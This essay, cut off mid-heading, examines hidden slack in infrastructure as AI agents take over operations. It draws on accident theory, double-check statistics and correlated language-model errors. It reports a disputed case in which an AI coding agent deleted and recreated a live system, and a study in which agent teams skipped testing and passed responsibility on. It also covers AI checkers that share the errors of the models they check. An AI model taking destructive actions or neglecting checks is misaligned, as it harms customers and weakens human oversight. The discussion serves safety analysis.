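# Hidden slack in infrastructure and its erosion as AI agents automate operations

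## What slack is and why much of it is unrecorded

Infrastructure means the systems that supply a society with water, power, communications and transport, and the computer networks that control them. Operations is the daily work of running, changing, monitoring and repairing those systems. People have always done most of that work, but some of it is now passing to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in other systems, with a person approving few or none of the steps.

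Slack is spare time, people, copies, equipment, knowledge or goodwill that can absorb a disturbance. Some of it is designed redundancy, such as a standby generator or a nightly backup, which somebody planned as protection, documented and paid for. The rest is hidden slack. A system can depend on it for years, even though nothing in a design document, budget or contract would lead a planner to count on it.

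In a hypothetical case, an operator at a water-treatment plant has an order to close a valve so that a crew can replace a meter. The written procedure is to confirm the work order and then close the valve. Something about the job bothers the operator, who phones a colleague from the weekend shift. The colleague remembers that contractors shut the bypass line on Saturday and never reopened it, so closing the valve would cut off water to a hospital. The operator opens the bypass and closes the valve half an hour late. No rule required the call, and the plant's log shows a routine valve closure.

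An AI agent that took over this job and followed the procedure perfectly would confirm the order and close the valve, and the hospital would lose its water. An agent that could read a position sensor on the bypass might do the job faster and more safely than the operator. Which agent the plant gets depends a good deal on whether the people who set up the agent knew that the phone call was part of the job.

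### An older idea from economics

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economists Richard Cyert and James March defined organisational slack as the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to keep workers, managers, owners and suppliers from leaving. Slack grows in good years, as wages run a little high and departments keep staff they could do without, and the firm draws it down in bad years. Cyert and March thought slack steadied the firm even though it arose from ordinary bargaining and managers had not built it deliberately.

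Safety researchers later borrowed the word. Herrera (2016), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, reported the engineer Tarcisio Saurin's definition of slack as the pool of resources beyond the minimum needed for a given level of output. The underlying problem is that waste could be defined the same way. Saurin (2017), in *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack*, warned that lean production, a management method based on removing waste, can use up the slack that a complex system needs to handle unexpected variation. The conference abstract *Making room for slack* similarly predicts that managers will probably see any standing buffer of extra resources as waste, and that pressure will build to use it for something else. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a related pressure, under which everyday work drifts towards the edge of safe operation. These warnings mostly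 concern slack that a manager can at least see, whereas hidden slack has no budget line for anyone to defend.

### Perrow and the normal accident

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, people began to debate how much slack a hazardous system needs, and what kind. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the accident to build a theory, which he summarised in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001). Four things failed at the plant. Three of them had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

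Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which its parts can affect one another in ways its operators did not expect. It is high in a chemical plant, where waste heat from one stage may warm another, so that a fault in the first shows up in a seemingly unrelated part of the plant. It is low in an assembly line. A system is tightly coupled when one process follows another so closely that there is no time or buffer to intervene. Its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and only one method will reach the goal. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because the water can't be stopped once the dam fails, but the cause of the failure is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse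 a bad decision.

Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable. Every part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators, so designers add safeguards. But in a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer foresaw, and the combination can defeat the safeguards and baffle the staff. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident because it is inherent in the system, however rare. Trying harder does not eliminate such accidents, and adding more safeguards may not help either. Perrow cited the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that redundancy can do more harm than good.

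A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once and saw no clear solution short of massive redesign.

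Perrow comes close to defining hidden slack when he writes that buffers and redundancies in a loosely coupled system are "fortuitously available", whereas those in a tightly coupled system are "designed-in, deliberate". Loose coupling gives people time to improvise, for example by looking for a spare part that nobody listed. Without that time, the only useful buffers are those a designer thought of in advance, and Perrow argues that designers cannot think of everything. Speeding up a process can therefore destroy slack without removing any resources, as when a valve closes before anyone can phone the colleague from the weekend shift.

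The two sorts of system are less distinct than this suggests. Even at Three Mile Island, the textbook case of a tightly coupled plant, an unplanned second look made a large difference. By Perrow's account, the whole core might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw the problem fresh. After many computers mishandled the change of date in 2000 and the failures stayed isolated, Perrow conceded that the world was not as tightly coupled as many had thought, though he noted that extensive repairs beforehand and general alertness had helped. He urged researchers to study a kind of resilience that his theory had neglected, in which operators and even customers discover paths that no engineer planned.

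Luck is different from slack. When a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded in 1974, few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were away shopping, because it was a Saturday. Their absence saved lives, but nobody could have called on it as a resource.

### The high-reliability reply

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's pessimism. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself as its first members. They studied air traffic control, Pacific Gas & Electric's electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. These organisations did dangerous, fast, technical work every day and very rarely failed badly.

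Aircraft carriers were the extreme case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described ships whose crews turned over almost completely every forty months or so, yet still landed jets safely on a short, moving deck. Part of the explanation was designed redundancy, such as duplicate radar antennas and computers, but the researchers were more interested in redundancy in decisions. During a landing, crew members in different parts of the ship talked constantly over several channels, and experienced listeners reacted almost at once to anything that sounded wrong. In the centre that directs combat, a number of people were "just watching", keeping track of one another's jobs. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, with no penalty for being mistaken. Perrow's local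 control therefore existed inside a steep military hierarchy, which suggests that his dilemma is less absolute than he feared.

The Navy clearly intended some of this. But Rochlin and colleagues found that the crews had written down only part of what made it work. Shore schools and manuals taught individual tasks, and crews learned how those tasks fit together from people on board who already knew.

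Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the Berkeley group had chosen the wrong systems to refute Perrow. They argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors that barely interact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft, which "introduces essential slack into the system". They added that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. They also thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a remedy, when engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling.

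The objection about coupling is strong. A carrier can wave off a jet and let it try again, so it is not tightly coupled in the way a reactor is. The Berkeley studies therefore provide little evidence on whether good organisation can keep a system safe when it has no time to spare. The objection does not affect their other finding, that much of what kept these ships safe was not in any manual. If anything, the two sides agree more than they admit, since both attribute the safety of carriers to some kind of spare capacity.

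### Resilience engineering

From the early 2000s a third group of researchers, who called their field resilience engineering, asked instead why complex systems work as often as they do. One of the field's basic distinctions, between work as imagined and work as done, goes back to French ergonomics in the 1950s. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defined the first as the assumptions people hold about how work should go and the second as what actually happens. Everyone's day departs from its plan, but people who plan their own work notice and adjust. The gap becomes serious when one group writes the procedure and another carries it out elsewhere and later, because the writers get little feedback and rely on information that is partly out of date. Hollnagel argued that no procedure can prescribe work precisely, because it would have to assume conditions that seldom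 stay the same. He wanted managers to stop treating the gap as disobedience and use it as information about the job.

Herrera recounts that Saurin applied the distinction to slack, separating slack as imagined from slack as done. An organisation's records may include a backup generator that will not start and omit a retired fitter who lives nearby and always comes when called. An audit based on those records will repeat both errors.

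David Woods, another founder of the field, developed a theory of what slack is for. Every system has finite resources and a changing environment, so it eventually meets events outside the range it can handle. A brittle system collapses quickly when this happens. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) uses the term "graceful extensibility" for the opposite quality, the ability to stretch further when a surprise arrives. The condition to watch for is saturation, when current demands have used up a unit's capacity to respond. Two operators handling one alarm can cope with a second, but if six alarms have saturated them, a seventh that would be trivial on a quiet day may bring the plant down. The plant's average performance doesn't show this risk, because spare capacity matters only when demands approach the limit of what the plant can handle.

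Woods based his theory on patterns across case studies of emergency rooms, space missions and web companies, not on measured rates. One pattern that bears directly on automation is that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them believe, because staff anticipate trouble and quietly fill the gaps. Others in the organisation then see no need for the spare capacity and unintentionally cut the resources that produce it.

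### Five kinds of hidden slack

Infrastructure has five kinds of hidden slack. The water plant can illustrate each one, alongside the designed redundancy that would do the same job.

| Kind | At the water plant | Why it is there | Planned counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second checks | The colleague who answers the phone | The two have worked together for years | A compulsory second signature |
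| Leftover copies | An old laptop with last year's control settings | Nobody got round to wiping it | A tested backup |
| Manual skill | Staff who can run the pumps when the screens go dark | They learned the job before the plant had screens | Regular drills in manual operation |
| Outside help | A pump supplier who sends an engineer on a Sunday | Long and friendly dealings | An emergency-service contract |
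| Spare time | The half hour before the meter crew arrives | Loose scheduling | A compulsory waiting period |

Anyone can pay to turn an entry in the second column into the matching entry in the fourth. Until someone does, the plant has the protection only as long as the reason in the third column lasts.

Manual skill rests largely on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and have not written down. Outside help resembles what Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, called reciprocity: one unit gives up some of its own limited resources to help another and trusts that the other will return the favour. Woods noted that the helper loses something, so a unit that managers judge only on its own targets has a reason to stop helping. The Navy cut into spare time on one carrier the Berkeley researchers studied, shortening its training period by two weeks to save money. The crew had to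 finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise at sea. They managed, but according to Rochlin and colleagues, the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

The kinds of slack also depend on one another. The phone call at the water plant required both a colleague who remembered the bypass and half an hour in which to ask. If the plant cuts the weekend shift, it loses a second check, some manual skill and some spare time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate protections at once. They look for such failures among pumps and power supplies, but nobody looks for them among unrecorded protections.

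### Why it goes unrecorded

Much hidden slack is a by-product of practices adopted for other reasons. The Navy rotates its officers from job to job because it wants generalists and because long tours at sea are very hard on officers' personal lives. As a result, most officers on a carrier know several jobs besides their own and could step into them in an emergency. An accountant would see the expense of constant retraining but not the emergency cover, because the Navy didn't buy that cover separately.

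Some slack goes unrecorded because it breaks the rules. Woods described how organisations tend to treat a surprise as proof that someone failed to follow the plan, and respond by pressing staff harder to follow procedure. The staff still have to make the system run, so their adaptations go "underground". An operator who skips a step to prevent an outage may be punished if this fails, and so has good reason not to mention it when it works. The log then shows the official procedure working perfectly, and automation based on the log will follow that procedure without the operator's adaptation.

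The most general reason slack goes unrecorded is that when it works, there is no incident to investigate. Hollnagel observed that investigators have to explain how work was done when something goes wrong, but almost never when it goes right. Perrow similarly complained that accident inquiries blame the conditions at the scene without visiting plants that had the same conditions and no accident. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in engineering terms. Reliability is the probability that a system does not fail, and people can see how well the system responds to failure only when it does fail. Skill also hides the work. According to Woods's "fluency law", people who have adapted well to a hard job make it look easy.

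Aircraft carriers show how much information goes unrecorded this way. Steel cables stop each landing aircraft, and crews must set four separate arresting engines for its speed and weight. Too heavy a setting can tear out the tailhook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people may listen in on the settings. Rochlin and colleagues estimated from veterans' recollections that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences. Wrong settings that somebody corrected in time were "nonreportable", so the Navy kept no record of them.

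That omission matters because the estimate does not show how many errors the listeners catch. Let *e* be the chance that a crew first sets an engine wrongly, and *c* the share of wrong settings that somebody catches. If every uncaught error is serious, the rate of serious errors is *e* × (1 − *c*), which the estimate puts at one in a million. Crews might make one error in 100,000 settings and the listeners catch 90 per cent of them, or crews might make one in 1,000 and the listeners catch 99.9 per cent. Both would produce the same safety record. Without the listeners, serious errors would become ten times as common in the first case and a thousand times as common in the second. Over a deployment of 30,000 to 40,000 settings, there would probably be none in the first case and thirty or forty in the second.

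Writing everything down in advance is hard. The Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the carrier *Carl Vinson*. For it to work as intended, somebody would have had to enter almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran. Rochlin and colleagues judged this nearly impossible without a considerable special effort to collect the information. They thought that probably no single person in the Navy was familiar with all of the ship's tasks and how they fitted together.

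## Human double-checks and what replaces them

The phone call at the water plant was a second check, and its value depended on how likely the colleague was to notice something the operator had missed. Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents calculate this with a standard method, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) gave the US nuclear regulator in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The method assigns each human task a probability of error and then adjusts it for dependence, the degree to which a second check is more likely to miss an error because the first one missed it. For instance, two operators who trained together may share a wrong belief about a valve, or the second may read less closely after seeing the first one's signature.

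### What a second check is worth

The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines the five formulas into one. Let *k* be the chance that the second checker, working independently, misses an error, and let *a* be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. If the first checker has missed an error, the chance that the second misses it too is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*.

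Suppose two checkers each miss 1 error in 100. The share of errors that both miss is the result of the formula multiplied by the first checker's miss rate of 1 in 100.

| Dependence | Value of *a* | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,681 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
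| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying the two error rates gives the top row. Even low dependence between the checkers lets through about six times as many errors, and at complete dependence the second checker catches none of the errors the first one misses.

Dependence also limits how much a better checker can help. When *a* is 1/20, the second checker misses at least 5 per cent of what the first missed, however careful they are, so the second check cuts errors at most twentyfold. Two checkers who each miss 1 error in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million if they were independent, but about 1 in 20,000 at low dependence.

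Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these values of *a* and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. They estimated dependence from records of student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the pairs were successive actions in one procedure, not one person checking another. The estimates are also biased upward because the listed pairs all had at least one double failure.

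Still, in one of their preliminary results, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the control display. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has developed a newer model in which analysts trace how a first failure changes the context of later actions. Both raise the question of how much the person doing a second check relies on what the first person saw.

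### How people check when someone else is checking

The formula assumes that adding a second checker leaves the first one's care unchanged. Scott Sagan, whose doubts about redundancy Perrow cited, thought this was often false. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he studied near misses with American nuclear weapons, and in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) he applied his argument to guards at nuclear sites. Sagan accepted the engineers' point that backups can fail together from one cause. He added that people who know somebody else is watching may shirk, and that managers who feel protected may run a system closer to its limits. Backups can also hide faults, because staff may not learn that a part has failed if another silently takes over.

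Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second check even when the two checkers' errors are independent. If each person relaxes because the other is there, and so misses 1 error in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the pair will miss 1 in 100, the same as one careful person working alone. Sagan argued mostly from case histories and organisation theory, so his work doesn't give a rate for this. Shirking is not inevitable, since the many listeners on the aircraft carriers the Berkeley group studied did react when a setting sounded wrong.

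Hospitals have better data on double-checking. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a child. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital and record how they checked each of 5,140 doses given to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

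Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of these checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result. Among these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no clear difference in errors between those that were double-checked and those that were not. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work better. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

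For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. The double-checked doses had 29 per cent lower odds of an error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The checks weren't assigned at random, so the nurses who asked for them may simply have been more careful. A check may also work better when somebody asks for it because something seems wrong, as the operator at the water plant did. If so, abolishing compulsory checks might do little harm, while having fewer nurses within earshot might do more, even though a hospital's procedures would list only the compulsory checks.

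Human approval of AI actions has a similar weakness. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reported that Amazon's top security engineer considers the practice broken because people are inconsistent and their judgement degrades with repetition. An operator who has approved two hundred harmless valve changes in a morning is unlikely to give the next one much thought. An AI checker should therefore be compared with the tired or hurried colleague the plant actually has, who may be much worse than 1 in 100.

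### When the second checker is a model

An AI model can check every change at any hour, which no human colleague can do. How much protection it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the person or model that did the work, and the evidence is discouraging when another model did it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent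 for random guessing.

Choosing a model from a different company helped less than one might hope. On the larger set of models, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8, so most of the agreement also occurred between unrelated models. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. The models in the study are well behind today's, and if that pattern has continued, the best current models share more of their remaining errors. Some of the pattern may be an artefact, because when the official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right one and the method will count this as a shared error.

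The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, whereas *a* is the chance that the second model errs at all when the first has. Their figure applies most directly to a system in which two models answer separately and a disagreement raises an alarm. On the first leaderboard, 60 per cent of double errors would raise no alarm. Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The judging model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

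People share mistakes too, and Kim and colleagues did not measure human pairs on the same questions. They cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. That is some reason to expect higher dependence between models than between colleagues, though creative writing is very different from checking a valve order.

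A checker's dependence on the agent can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose an agent makes an error it doesn't notice in 1 case in 100. Adding a second model that misses only 1 error in 1,000 on its own, but tends to miss the same errors as the agent, would lower the rate of uncaught errors to about 1 in 200. Adding a distracted engineer who misses 1 error in 10, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, would lower it to 1 in 1,000. A plant that chose between the two checkers using a standard test would pick the model and have five times as many uncaught errors.

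The remedy is a checker that works differently, and it need not be a person. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes a technique from Amazon's cloud division for finding rare bugs in open-source software that the most advanced models miss. It pairs AI with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions by mathematical logic. A logical proof can fail, but usually for different reasons than a language model's guess. It also covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. At the water plant, a proof that the agent had followed the valve procedure would have passed, because nobody had written down that the bypass must be open.

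### Agents working in teams

Many companies now divide work among several agents, which might seem to add checkers to each piece of work automatically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine. In the team, a manager agent split the job among eight coding agents. All the agents on a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

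One job was to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge hospital patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, to see which goal the agents would put first. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

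Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and found what they call diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients and, when they did notice, to fix it. An agent that had finished its own part often treated the failure as somebody else's responsibility. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the analysis does not prove that they caused the gap. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, most teams again did worse than single agents, but the same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the difference, a share that was not statistically significant.

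Peer review did not reliably fix the problem. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, although a similar rule worked on the aircraft carriers, where every sailor had a duty to stop a dangerous landing. The best approach was to name one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis job, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, while an agent working alone raised it by 24.

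These experiments concern a choice between goals, so they do not directly measure how often a team of agents would overlook a fault in a power grid, and they cover only one company's models. But they suggest that more agents do not necessarily mean more checking. Nine agents checked less than one did, apparently because each had a narrower job. A single engineer responsible for a whole system routinely looks across the boundaries between its parts, and an operator who replaces that engineer with specialised agents will have to assign that task explicitly.

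### The Cost Explorer interruption

Two incidents at Amazon involved AI tools, live systems and a second check that was missing or weak. Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused them.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relayed a newspaper's account, based on four people familiar with the matter, of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage involving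 an AI tool "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless a user changes the setting.

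Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". The newspaper reported that Amazon had conceded there was another incident, but not one that affected any AWS service customers use. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides seem to accept that something happened but disagree about whether to attribute it to AWS.

Much of the dispute over the December incident is about which cause to blame. Excess permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same thing. But the public accounts don't establish whether an engineer working by hand would have deleted a live system without hesitating or asking someone, or whether Kiro requested authorisation first. If it did, the request went to the engineer who had set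 the task, and someone who has misjudged a task is badly placed to catch the mistake a few minutes later.

There is less disagreement about the missing check. Amazon did not rebut the claim that the change needed no second approval, and its own list of new safeguards includes "mandatory peer review for production access" (production means the live systems that customers use). If the newspaper's sources are right that such changes normally needed two people, the check was deliberate, and AWS lost it by accident when it let a tool inherit one person's permissions. AWS then put the second person back, which required no new technology. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the columnist Corey Quinn (2026) pointed out that peer review requires the people whom Amazon had been laying off by the thousands.

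### The retail outages of March 2026

The later dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, where customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours on 5 March 2026. According to the *Financial Times*, this was one of four severe incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarised the newspaper's report that a document for an internal meeting on 10 March had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. The reference was deleted before the meeting, but the newspaper had seen both versions of the document.

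Amazon published another rebuttal, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon classed this as user error too, and said its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. It added that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial assertions.

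Amazon did not say which incident this was. NDTV, relaying a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, linked the company's AI assistant Q to a disruption on 2 March, when the site showed wrong delivery times and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. That is probably the wiki case. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, which the documents attributed to a change someone deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process. The worst outage of the week therefore seems to have happened because a person skipped a check, and no role for AI has been established.

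Public records have not distinguished between these cases. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, attributes severe outages in both Amazon's shop and AWS to AI-assisted code. The entry presents this as fact, but Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved in the March incidents and that they affected AWS.

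Amazon and the press also disagreed about whether the company had brought in new approval rules. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's technology, planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and said in its public post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. But according to the documents NDTV described, Treadwell announced a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for about 335 critical systems that required two people to review an engineer's work before any code change.

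These accounts may all be accurate. Amazon could require extra review for every change to a critical system and still truthfully deny having a rule specifically for engineers who use AI tools. Under either rule, AI-assisted changes to those systems would get more human review. Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, some based on AI agents and some on fixed rules, which suggests that Amazon saw the extra reviewers as a temporary measure.

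More reviewers help only if they look at something the first engineer did not. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) about an AI assistant that wrote valid-looking code based on false assumptions about the company's system. Loker thought the code might have passed a quick review, and said it would have taken down the company's database. The wiki case is similar. An engineer who opens an old page may notice its date or a reference to a retired system, but an AI tool's summary can leave both out. A second engineer who relied on that summary, or a second model that searched the same wiki, would probably have approved the change. Someone who had worked on the system since the page went out of date might have stopped it.

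## Leftover copies and disconnected machines

The wiki page at Amazon caused trouble because it was out of date, but an out-of-date copy of data can be valuable, since whatever ruined the current version may not have reached it.

### Why good copies fail together

Many large computer systems keep a live duplicate of their data, a practice engineers call replication. When somebody changes a record on the main machine, software makes the same change on the duplicate, usually within seconds. If a disk fails, the duplicate takes over and little or no work is lost. But the software copies a mistaken deletion just as quickly. A separate copy made last night still holds the deleted records, so anyone who notices the mistake before the next copy replaces it loses at most a day's work.

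Adding more copies does little about this. If each copy has a chance *q* of failing by itself in a given year, and *c* is the chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, then the chance of losing all *n* copies is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *qⁿ*. This is similar to the formula for a second checker. If *q* is 1 in 10 and *c* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing everything is about 1 in 10 with one copy, 1 in 91 with two and 1 in 500 with three. With 150 copies it is about 1 in 1,000, because extra copies don't reduce *c*.

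To lower *c*, an organisation needs copies that differ in a way that matters to the cause of the loss. A copy stored far away can survive a fire, and a copy made before a mistake won't contain it.

| What goes wrong | Live duplicate in another city, same account | Last night's copy, same account | Unplugged machine in the same building |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disk fails | Survives | Survives | Survives |
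| Someone deletes records by mistake | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| Malware spreads through the network | Lost | Lost if the network can reach it | Survives |
| The cloud provider deletes the account | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| The building burns down | Survives | Survives if stored elsewhere | Lost |

The unplugged machine rates well in this table, though its data may be a year old. It is also the copy an organisation is least likely to have made on purpose.

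### Maersk and the power cut

On 27 June 2017, the malware NotPetya hit Maersk, the Danish company that ships about one in five of the world's containers. Attackers had hidden it in updates to a Ukrainian tax program. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), attributes the attack to Russia and traces Maersk's infection to one computer in Odessa. The malware exploited a flaw in Windows and also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers, so it could spread to machines that didn't have the flaw. Its purpose was destruction, although it displayed a ransom demand.

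Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold a network's accounts and permissions. They constantly copied one another, so if one failed, the others could restore it. This was a sensible defence against losing a few servers, but Maersk had not planned for losing all of them at once. Andrew Powell, who became the company's security chief a year later, said most of the damage was done within seven minutes. According to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, a report of a talk Powell gave in 2019, the malware was designed to destroy any backup it could reach online. Powell said the company thought it had "nothing to restart the network with."

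Maersk had other backups, but they were of little use without the systems needed to find and open them. Steinberg and colleagues report that the recovery team found copies of most of Maersk's individual servers, but had no easy way to restore the company's logistics data without a domain controller. Adam Banks, who led the response, said in a 2025 talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that the index to the backups was on an infected server.

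Staff in Britain phoned hundreds of colleagues around the world and eventually found one undamaged domain controller, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Accounts agree about the power cut but differ on where the machine was. Steinberg and colleagues, like the *Wired* article they draw on, place it in Ghana. They write that the office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and a colleague flew it on to Britain. Powell and Banks both said the machine was in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks led the recovery, which favours Lagos, and the handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. Banks estimated that the surviving copy shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

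Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) estimated the attack's effect on profits at $200–300 million, mostly from revenue lost in July. In Maersk's *2017 Annual Report*, the chief executive put it at $250–300 million. Banks's later figure for the attack and recovery was $700 million, excluding lost revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the company's estimates, because it is much higher yet leaves out what the company had called the largest item. Some of the gap may be due to accounting, since spending on new systems does not all count against one year's profit.

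The timing of the power cut was luck, but the chance that some controller would be off at any given moment depended on how Maersk ran its offices. Suppose each of 150 controllers is offline for 44 hours a year, at times unrelated to the others. The chance that at least one is offline at a random moment is then about 53 per cent. If better power supplies and maintenance cut the downtime to 9 hours a year, the chance falls to 14 per cent, and at just under an hour a year it is 1.5 per cent. Each improvement would be good engineering for ordinary purposes. But if Maersk had bought the African office a reliable generator in 2016, the controller there would have been online during the attack and the last copy would have been lost, even with no change to the backup system.

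### A snapshot taken for something else

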